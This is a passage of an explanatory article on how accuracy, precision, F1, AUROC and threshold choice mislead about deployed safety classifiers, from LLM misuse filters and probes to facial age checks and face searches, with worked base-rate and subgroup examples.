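# Why headline accuracy figures mislead about deployed safety classifiers

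## What does a safety classifier do, and what does its accuracy figure count?

A safety classifier is a model that scores an input, an output or a person and uses the score to trigger a protective action, such as blocking a message, flagging a conversation for human review or asking a customer for identity papers. AI companies use safety classifiers to catch chatbot requests for help with weapons or malware. Shops and websites use them to keep minors away from goods and content legally restricted to adults. Developers usually summarize a classifier's performance with one average, most often the share of test cases it got right. This headline accuracy combines different kinds of errors, made on a particular mix of cases at a particular setting, so nobody can tell from it how many errors of each kind the classifier made.

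Deployed classifiers differ in what they read. A text classifier reads what a user writes, what a chatbot replies, or both. Anthropic runs one on part of its chatbot Claude's traffic to find conversations about building nuclear weapons. Other text classifiers are open for anyone to download. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a request or a reply and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm in its policy.

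A probe is a small classifier that developers train on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes for every token (a word or a piece of one), rather than on the text itself. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind drew on their findings when it put probes into Gemini, its main language model. Their probes check the user's prompt. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token while the model is still generating its answer, so they can raise an alarm before the answer is finished.

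In a facial age check, software estimates a person's age from a photograph, and the shop or website compares the estimate with an age limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software and says it could be used to control alcohol sales and access to mature content online.

### From score to action

All of these systems score an input, use a threshold to turn the score into a decision, and then act on that decision. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues describe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the whole prompt, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the company can run a countermeasure instead of simply letting the model answer.

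Somebody chooses the threshold, and it need not be a single number. Iris Content Guard by default flags an item when any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a classifier that scores a chatbot's reply token by token and flags the reply when one token reaches 0.975 or two consecutive tokens both reach 0.70. The higher threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches replies that gradually become harmful. The application determines what happens next. It may cut the reply off, replace the rest of it, or let it finish and send it to a reviewer.

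*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual rule for age checks Challenge-T. Anyone whose estimated age is T or more passes, and anyone with a lower estimate must prove their age another way. Where the legal limit is 18, T is often 25, so someone under 18 is still stopped if the software guesses up to seven years too high.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes the structure these classifiers share. Each one computes a score s and outputs "violation" exactly when s ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold, so its false-alarm and miss rates both depend on θ. An error rate therefore applies to a model only at a particular threshold.

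### Counting the outcomes

Suppose a company tests a filter for harmful prompts on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 benign prompts, and the filter misclassifies 50 of each.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 4,950 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 5,000 |
| Benign prompt | 50 false positives (FP) | 4,950 true negatives (TN) | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

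Nearly every figure developers quote is a ratio of these four counts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with "unsafe" as the positive class.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning for the filter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Share of all prompts it got right | 99% |
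| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful prompts it flagged | 99% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful prompts it missed | 1% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign prompts it flagged | 1% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged prompts that were harmful | 99% |
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all cases | Share of all prompts that were harmful | 50% |
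| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 99% |

The measures all come to 99% because the invented test has equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and equal numbers of misses and false alarms. If all 100 mistakes were misses, accuracy would still be 99%, but the filter would miss 2% of harmful prompts and flag no benign ones. If all 100 were false alarms, accuracy would still be 99%, but the filter would catch every harmful prompt and flag 2% of benign ones. The same accuracy figure can therefore describe three filters that behave quite differently. Precision also depends on the even mix of harmful and benign prompts, and falls steeply when harmful prompts are rare.

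A classifier's operating point is the pair of rates it has at its deployed threshold, here an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 99%. These are the rates that affect users and reviewers.

Papers on text classifiers favour F1 as a summary measure. *RePolicy* (2026) notes that F1 leaves out true negatives, so correctly leaving harmless material alone does not directly raise a classifier's score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows that a rule that answers "unsafe" to everything scores F1 = 2π / (1 + π), where π is the prevalence of unsafe cases. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which 52.7% of the cases are unsafe, this rule scores 0.690, higher than five real models that scored between 0.30 and 0.57. On the invented test, the same rule would get an F1 of 0.667 and an accuracy of 50%.

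AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one. Calculating it exactly requires the prompts' scores, which the table of outcomes doesn't include, but the table does limit the possible values. The invented test contains 5,000 × 5,000, or 25 million, pairs of a harmful and a benign prompt. In 4,950 × 4,950 of them (98.01%), the harmful prompt is above the threshold and the benign one below it, so the harmful prompt scores higher. In 50 × 50 of them (0.01%), the benign prompt scores higher. In the remaining 1.98%, both prompts fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order can't be determined without their scores. The filter's AUROC therefore lies between 0.9801 and 0.9999. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing models in a laboratory, but it doesn't give a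 deployed product's error rates at the one threshold the product uses.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

A content filter's positive class is harmful material, so a false positive is a harmless prompt or reply that the filter flags. NIST's age tests instead treat "old enough" as the positive finding, so a false positive there is an under-age person whom the software passes without a further check.

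A low FPR therefore means that a filter wrongly flags few innocent users, but in age tests it means that few children pass as adults. Anyone who assumes the term means the same thing in both fields will read the results backwards. A false negative is harm that gets through a filter, but in age tests it is an adult who has to show identity papers. Hanaoka and colleagues count false negatives by comparing the estimated age with the challenge age, not with the person's true age. A 20-year-old whom the software correctly judges to be 20 is a false negative under a Challenge-25 rule, because the rule still stops an adult.

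### The figures developers quote

When Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier in August 2025, it led with 96% accuracy in preliminary testing, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) repeated the figure. Further down, Anthropic's announcement reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts.

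The announcement leaves out the share of test prompts that were harmful, but those figures are enough to calculate it. There were no false alarms, so every error was a miss. Misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). The accuracy figure depends partly on this share. With the same two error rates, the classifier would have scored 97.4% on an evenly split test.

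Accuracy can also mean something stricter. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 46.3% "multi-policy accuracy" for the larger of two open models that label text against a written policy. OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if every label matched. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only about 47% by this measure. On two public test sets, the same OpenAI model has F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. The classification results include neither an FPR nor an FNR, so a prospective user cannot tell whether the model errs by missing harm or by flagging harmless text.

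Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared 18 text classifiers by F1, which they call a "reliable indicator" of correct safety judgments. Their own breakdown of the errors gives good reason to doubt that. On user prompts, two of Meta's classifiers had similar F1 scores, 70.5% for LlamaGuard-2 and 73.1% for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard-3. But LlamaGuard-2 errs mostly by flagging safe material, while LlamaGuard-3 errs mostly by letting harmful material through. A company that switched from one to the other because of those scores would change the main kind of error it has to deal with.

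Sellers of age checks prefer mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years between estimated and true age. The American company ROC (2026) advertised its top rank by this measure on NIST's police mugshots. NIST uses MAE as its primary measure of age estimation, but Hanaoka and colleagues warn that it is the wrong measure for checking whether someone is over an age limit, because it does not show how many estimates are far too high. For example, an estimator that guesses three years too high on every face puts every 17-year-old at 20, so a Challenge-25 rule stops them all. An estimator that is exact on seven faces in ten and ten years too high on the other three has the same MAE, but it puts three 17-year-olds in ten at 27 and lets them through. The term "accuracy" can also mislead, because on NIST's report cards for individual algorithms it means the share of faces whose estimated age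 is within a given number of years of their true age, whichever side of the legal limit the estimate falls on.

### What an average leaves out

First, the accuracy figure omits prevalence, the share of conversations that are harmful. By the arithmetic above, about 73% of Anthropic's test set was harmful, but the company says nuclear conversations are rare in real use. The share of alarms that are justified depends heavily on prevalence.

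An average also doesn't show how the errors would change at another threshold. Iris Content Guard has an F1 of 88.8% on user requests, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model working from the same safety policy, has 88.5%. When Ovalle and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

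Error rates can also differ between subgroups of cases, such as people of one sex or texts of one type. Hanaoka and colleagues found that MAE over a whole set of photographs hides variation across sex and ethnicity. HaloGuard 2.0's headline figure is an F1 of 83.6%, averaged over six public test sets. Lenin and colleagues note that such a figure can miss failures on harmful answers of one to three tokens. A classifier that waits for a long run of high scores can never flag these answers, and they call this failure "invisible in aggregate F1" because most test sets contain few of them.

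Finally, the accuracy figure leaves out distribution shift, a difference between the test cases and those in actual use. Anthropic's classifier raised no false alarms on its synthetic prompts. But on real traffic, after events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

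## Why can an accurate classifier be wrong most times it raises an alarm?

In ordinary use, harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a small share of the harmless cases can outnumber all the harmful ones. The 99% filter from the invented test flags 99% of harmful prompts and 1% of benign ones. If it ran on one million prompts of which 100 were harmful, it would flag 99 harmful prompts and 9,999 benign ones.

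| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign prompt | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The filter classifies 990,000 of the 1,000,000 prompts correctly, so its accuracy is still 99%. But only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are correct, which makes its precision about 1%. A reviewer would have to read about 102 flagged prompts for every harmful one. A filter that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 harmful prompts.

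Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision for any mix of cases. Write π for the prevalence. A random prompt is harmful and sets off the filter with probability TPR × π. It is benign and sets off the filter with probability FPR × (1 − π). Precision is the harmful part of that total:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The rule is easier to use with odds, because an alarm multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by TPR / FPR. For this filter that ratio is 99, so odds of 1 to 9,999 before the alarm become 1 to 101 after it. A flagged prompt is about 98 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, but it is still probably harmless because harmful prompts are so rare.

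Lowering the filter's FPR would improve its precision far more than catching more harmful prompts. If it caught all 100 harmful prompts, its precision would rise only from 0.98% to 0.99%. If its FPR fell from 1% to 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999, and its precision would be about 50%. As a rule of thumb, about half of the alarms are correct when a filter catches nearly all harmful prompts and its FPR is about equal to their prevalence. This is a reason to care most about false alarms, which Kramár and colleagues weighted most heavily when they chose thresholds for their Gemini probes. They also tested the probes on ordinary user traffic, where nearly everything is harmless.

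### Why balanced tests hide the problem

Test builders have a good reason to include many harmful cases. If only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, they would need ten million prompts to get 1,000 harmful ones. But a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts gives a precision that the filter will not have in use. The same filter gives these results at different prevalences:

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
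|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 66.4% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.98% | 1.9% |

F1 falls because it is calculated partly from precision. An F1 score therefore depends on the test's mix of harmful and benign prompts as well as on the classifier, so scores from tests with different mixes are not comparable. TPR and FPR don't depend on the mix, because each is calculated within a single class, but they do depend on which harmful and benign prompts the test contains. Accuracy stays at 99% in every row only because this filter makes both kinds of error at the same rate. For a filter with unequal rates, accuracy approaches 1 − FPR as harmful prompts become rarer, and missed harmful prompts barely affect it.

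*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic in which a short instruction has Claude assess the safety of the conversation after each response. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of the alarms would be correct. If one in 100 were harmful, 44% would be correct.

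A precision of 7% can be acceptable when an alarm only puts a conversation in a queue, but it would be intolerable if every alarm closed an account. Claude's assessment includes a priority score so that human reviewers can start with the most serious cases. Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

### Small rates accumulate

A false positive rate usually applies to one decision, but people send many messages. Suppose a filter has a false positive rate of 0.1% per message and somebody sends 50 harmless ones. The chance that the filter flags none of them is 0.999^50, or 95.1%, so the chance of at least one false flag is 4.9%. Over 500 harmless messages, it is 39%.

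Face searches accumulate errors in the same way, but within a single search. A one-to-one comparison checks whether two photographs show the same person. A search compares one photograph with everybody in a database, so each person in the database is another chance for a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula that connects the false match rate (FMR) of a single comparison to the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. For a database of N people:

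FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

To compare error rates across groups, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate (FMR) is 0.00003, or three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. At that rate, the chance of a false match is 3% in a search of 1,000 people, 26% in a search of 10,000, and 95% in a search of 100,000. NIST also gives a shortcut, N × FMR, which works only when the FMR is far below 1/N. For 10,000 people, it gives 30% instead of 26%. To keep false matches to 1% of searches in a database of 10,000 people, the operator would need an FMR of about one in a million, 30 times lower.

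False matches affect the people involved. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* cites the case of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The US Federal Trade Commission said the company's face-search system produced "thousands of false-positive matches" and banned it from using such systems for five years.

### When errors are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that one false flag doesn't change the chance of another. The message calculation also requires every message to have the same FPR. Real traffic meets neither condition, because people keep writing about the same things. Anthropic's help page on Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters lists harmless content that can trigger them, including the long identifiers generated by version-control software, other encoded data, and long, complicated instructions. A programmer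 may paste such material every day, while someone who asks only for recipes may never do so.

If 100 people each send 50 harmless messages to a filter with an average FPR of 0.1%, the filter will raise about five false flags. If the errors are independent, those flags will usually fall on five different people. But if one person's messages have an FPR of 10% and everybody else's have an FPR of zero, the average FPR and the expected number of flags are the same, but all the flags fall on that one person, who is almost certain to get at least one. Clustered errors affect fewer people but make the filter much worse for them.

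In face searches, too, the chance of a false match depends on how many people in the database resemble the person in the photograph. NIST extends its formula to cover databases with several groups. Suppose false matches happen only between members of the same group, always at an FMR of 0.00003, and a database holds 9,000 people from one group and 1,000 from another. A search for someone who is not in the database has a 24% chance of a false match if they belong to the larger group and a 3% chance if they belong to the smaller one. The algorithm is equally good at telling members of either group apart, so the difference comes entirely from the make-up of the database. Real algorithms also make false matches across groups, so the actual pattern is less clear-cut.

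The formula doesn't fit every search algorithm either. Most algorithms run a search as N separate comparisons, but NIST warns that a "significant minority" do not. Some of these adjust the highest scores among non-matching faces so that the FPIR stays constant as the database grows. For those algorithms, the 26% figure would be wrong, and the operator would have to measure the FPIR by running real searches.

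### What developers have published about live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trains on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A prototype designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Very few users ask about such weapons, so nearly all of those refusals must have been mistakes. An improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic.

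The figure Anthropic publicized came from a narrower filter that covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users, the filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this rise was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise on chemistry questions, so the average over all conversations understates how often the filter refuses chemists' questions.

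Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a later system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In shadow deployment, a classifier normally judges real traffic without acting on its decisions. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or 500 in a million.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents its 0.05% flag rate as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. The measurement does not fully support either description, because Cunningham and colleagues counted every flagged query, harmful or not. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the share of traffic that was falsely flagged, and the classifier's precision is unknown. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, a million queries would contain ten harmful ones, and at most 2% of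 the 500 flags could be correct. If one in 2,000 were harmful, all 500 flags could be correct.

The 87% drop comes from comparing 0.05% of queries with 0.38% of conversations. A conversation usually contains several queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, a conversation of eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of containing a refusal, so the two systems could have been flagging at much the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues also report that a last-generation system refused 0.073% of production queries. That is a better comparison, and it makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more computation. The improvement since 2025 is therefore much clearer in the computation required, which fell to roughly 1% of that used to run the model, than in false flags.

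The later system uses little compute because it allows many false alarms at a stage where they do little damage. A probe reads all the traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier that uses more compute and helps make the final decision. Out of a million queries, the probe would flag 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. The user therefore still gets an answer after more than 99% of the probe's alarms.

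When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a rate per session instead of per request. The model's classifiers, which cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The hundredfold difference from the earlier 0.05% could largely reflect the change of unit, because a session can contain many requests. With 100 independent requests at 0.05% each, 4.9% of sessions would have at least one flag. Anthropic also made these classifiers broader and deliberately cautious, so the rate per request probably rose too, but the increase can't be calculated from the session figure.

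The effect of a false flag also changed. Earlier classifiers blocked the request, whereas Fable 5 usually passes it to a weaker model and notifies the user. According to Anthropic's help page, the current Fable 5.2 still works this way, although it blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

Users' experiences varied widely around the 5% average. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), so a biologist would have met the filter constantly and most other users rarely. A new cybersecurity classifier then shifted some of the burden to programmers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. In August an update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model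 by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, which mostly helped people with everyday health and study questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

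## How does moving the threshold change the errors?

When an operator raises a classifier's threshold, the classifier flags fewer cases of every kind, so false positives fall and misses rise. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. Take an invented filter whose scores follow two normal (bell-shaped) distributions, each with a standard deviation of 1. Benign prompts have a mean score of 0 and harmful prompts a mean of 3. Its error rates at six thresholds are:

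| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Share of harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 3.0 | 0.13% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 30.9% | 69.1% |

Moving the same model's threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 cuts false positives by a factor of 17 and roughly triples the misses.

Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the filter flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A filter that flagged prompts at random would follow the diagonal, because it would flag equal shares of harmful and benign prompts. An operator finds the highest FPR acceptable for the product and reads the TPR at that point off the curve.

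When harm is rare, that point is so close to the left edge that it can't be seen on a linear axis. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST study by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), uses a logarithmic axis because operators of face recognition typically aim for false match rates between one in a million and one in a hundred. It also plots misses instead of hits. A fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97% looks small, but it doubles the miss rate from 1.5% to 3%.

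Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its curve but never above it. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that, for any given information about a case, there is a best possible trade-off between the two kinds of error. An operator who needs fewer errors of both kinds therefore needs a better score or more information. The result assumes that the classifier's decisions don't change which cases it sees next.

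### What AUROC averages over

AUROC, the area under this curve, equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs below 1% make up a hundredth of the weight in that average. A classifier could catch nothing until its FPR reached 1%, catch everything from there on, and still have an AUROC of 0.99. Half of the weight goes to FPRs above 50%, where a filter would block most harmless messages.

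Suppose two classifiers, X and Y, each score 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. X scores 950 harmful prompts above every benign one and the other 50 below every benign one. Y scores all the harmful prompts above 950 benign ones but below the other 50. Both rank the harmful prompt higher in 950,000 of the million harmful-benign pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.95. At an FPR of 0.1%, which allows one false positive, X catches 95% of the harmful prompts and Y catches none. At an FPR of 5%, Y catches all of them and X still catches 95%.

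Real classifiers differ in the same way. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in the emails, web pages and records an AI agent reads. Liu ran fifteen specialized detectors and two general language models acting as judges. These are four of the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks:

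| Detector | AUROC | FPR at threshold 0.5 | TPR at threshold 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.82 | 20.0% | 58.6% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 0.83 | 20.0% | 73.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.90 | 6.7% | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.93 | 11.8% | 87.0% | 55.3% |

At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard and the Qwen judge catch similar shares of injections, but PIGuard raises three times as many false alarms. With its threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard is almost useless, because it catches little more than the 1% of injections that random flagging would catch.

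AUROC can even improve while detection at a low FPR gets worse. When Liu gave the small detector Sheltron the user's request as well as the text to check, its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't cover this use, so the result doesn't show how well the product works as intended. But anyone choosing by AUROC would have preferred the configuration that was worse at 1% FPR, and ranked it just above the Qwen judge.

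With some models, operators also have very few thresholds available. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model (a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe) that reasons before giving its verdict. About 99.8% of the model's scores were 0 or 1, so no threshold could separate its doubtful alarms from its well-founded ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

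### Costs and prevalence determine the threshold

F1 is calculated at a single threshold, so developers can search for the threshold with the highest F1. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) did this for two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, and found the peak near 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. A comparison at 0.5 may therefore understate what these models can do. But a company shouldn't deploy them at 0.1 just because F1 peaks there, since F1 gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight regardless of how much harm each causes.

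A better choice starts from what each error costs. Write c_M for the cost of a miss, c_F for the cost of a false alarm, π for the prevalence and θ for the threshold. Then:

expected cost per case = π × FNR(θ) × c_M + (1 − π) × FPR(θ) × c_F

Raising the threshold pays as long as the false alarms it removes cost more than the misses it adds. At the best threshold the two balance, which happens where a score is R times as common among harmful cases as among benign ones, with R = (1 − π)c_F / (πc_M). This assumes that higher scores are always stronger evidence of harm. For the invented filter with normal scores, the best threshold is 1.5 + ln(R)/3. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, it depends on the costs as follows:

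| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.03 | 0.12% | 49% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93% |

If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, about 94% of alarms are false at the threshold that minimizes the total harm from errors. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that someone set the threshold badly. If harmful prompts became one-tenth as common, the best threshold would rise from 2.27 to 3.03, just as it would if a miss became one-tenth as harmful.

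The same software can need different thresholds in different places. Grother and colleagues point out that at a locked door, a false negative makes a legitimate user try again, while a false positive admits an impostor. In a search for people a country has deported, a false negative is the security problem because it misses a deported person, while a false positive stops a legitimate visitor. The choice also depends on how common impostors are. At some doors they almost never try to get in, so only the false negative rate matters in practice.

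Many companies can't estimate what a miss would cost, so they cap one error rate and minimize the other. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security filter for language models, chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a false positive rate of at most 1%. It set this cap because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass the alarms when the rate exceeds roughly 1%.

### Choosing the threshold on the test set

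A developer who chooses the threshold on the test data and reports error rates on the same data makes the classifier look better than it is. Suppose a test has 100 benign prompts and the developer sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. The measured FPR is zero. But if the next benign prompt comes from the same source, it has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all 100, so the expected FPR in use is about 1%.

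Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign cases used for the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. The AgentDojo test had 585 benign outputs, so a 1% FPR allowed only five false alarms, and a few unusually high scores determined the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the Llama judge's TPR runs from 26.6% to 75.2%, so its two-point deficit against the Qwen judge is very weak evidence that it is the worse detector.

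Setting the threshold on separate data removes the optimistic bias from the reported error rates, but the rates remain uncertain. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tested a detector of watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify AI-generated text. Over 20 random splits of the data, thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate produced rates between 2.4% and 8.6% on the held-out part. The average was 4.8%, close to the target, but a company that calibrates only once could get a rate well above or below it.

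Gate AI's developers chose their threshold using the model's scores on examples outside its training data, so that examples it was trained on wouldn't make it look better than it is. To measure the final error rates fairly, a developer still needs other examples that weren't used to train the model or choose the threshold.

### One threshold, two groups

Now suppose the filter's benign prompts come from two groups of users. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Group B sends a tenth of the benign prompts, and the same threshold applies to both groups.

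| Threshold | FPR in A | FPR in B | B's rate divided by A's | Pooled FPR | B's share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 21.7% | 2.2 | 11.2% | 19% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 | 1.24% | 27% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 | 0.138% | 35% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 | 0.015% | 42% |

The difference of half a standard deviation is modest, and most scores in the two groups overlap. But false positives come only from the upper tail, where a normal distribution shrinks by a larger factor with each step outward. Raising group B's scores by 0.5 has the same effect on its FPR as lowering its threshold by 0.5, which flags proportionally many more people when the threshold is far out in the tail.

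At the second threshold, the pooled rate is 1.24%, close to group A's 1%, because nine tenths of the traffic comes from group A. An operator who saw only the pooled rate would not suspect that members of group B face more than three times group A's risk of a false flag.

Moving from the second threshold to the stricter third one lowers both groups' error rates. The gap between the rates shrinks from 2.4 percentage points to 0.38, but their ratio grows from 3.4 to 4.8. The stricter threshold therefore looks fairer if only the gap is reported and less fair if only the ratio is, so readers need both groups' rates.

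Whether the ratio grows depends on the shape of the tail. If the scores fell off exponentially instead, the same shift would produce the same ratio at every threshold in the tail. An evaluator therefore can't work out the ratio at a strict threshold from a measurement at a loose one without knowing the tail's shape. Evaluators should measure the ratio at the threshold the product will use.

### Why NIST compares groups at a fixed threshold

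Researchers often compare groups by setting a separate threshold for each, so that all have the same FPR, and then comparing the misses. Grother and colleagues object that the vast majority of biometric systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. They write that comparing groups at equal FPRs ends up "hiding excursions in false positive rates and misstating false negative rates".

In the two-group example, suppose all of group B's scores are half a point higher than group A's, so that harmful prompts have a mean score of 3 in group A and 3.5 in group B.

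| Comparison | FPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in A | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, equal FPR | 1% | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| One threshold of 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 75% | 88% |

At equal FPRs the groups look identical, since their curves coincide and both have an AUROC of 0.983. This comparison is useful for checking whether the classifier separates harmful from benign equally well within each group. But the real product applies one threshold to everyone, so its users would experience the second row, where group B gets more false alarms and fewer misses.

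Grother and colleagues followed their own rule in one test by setting each algorithm's threshold to produce one false match in 10,000 comparisons of white men, then applying that threshold to the other groups. They found that false positives often differed between groups by factors of 10 to 100. They also recommended discounting an earlier study of how face recognition performance varies by age, ethnicity and sex, partly because it compared groups at equal false match rates.

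The same principle applies to text. Liu's TPRs at 1% FPR use a different threshold for each benchmark, so they don't show how false alarms would vary at a single threshold. Liu also reports results at the fixed default threshold, where ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Gate AI's evaluation instead calculates the threshold each data source would need to reach the same FPR. If those thresholds differ widely, a single threshold can't suit all the sources.

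An operator who discovers such a difference has two obvious remedies, and Grother and colleagues explain the drawbacks of each. One is to raise the common threshold until the worse-off group meets the target, but this increases misses in every group. In the example, bringing group B's FPR down to 1% requires a threshold of 2.83. The TPR then falls from 75% to 57% in group A and from 88% to 75% in group B. Group A's FPR drops to 0.24%, below the 1% target.

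Separate thresholds would avoid that loss, but the system would have to identify each person's group. At a border, it might read this from a passport. Grother and colleagues warn that impostors could then seek out stolen passports from countries whose citizens get a lower threshold. A text filter has no such document, so it would have to infer the group from the writing and would sometimes be wrong.

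### When no threshold is good enough

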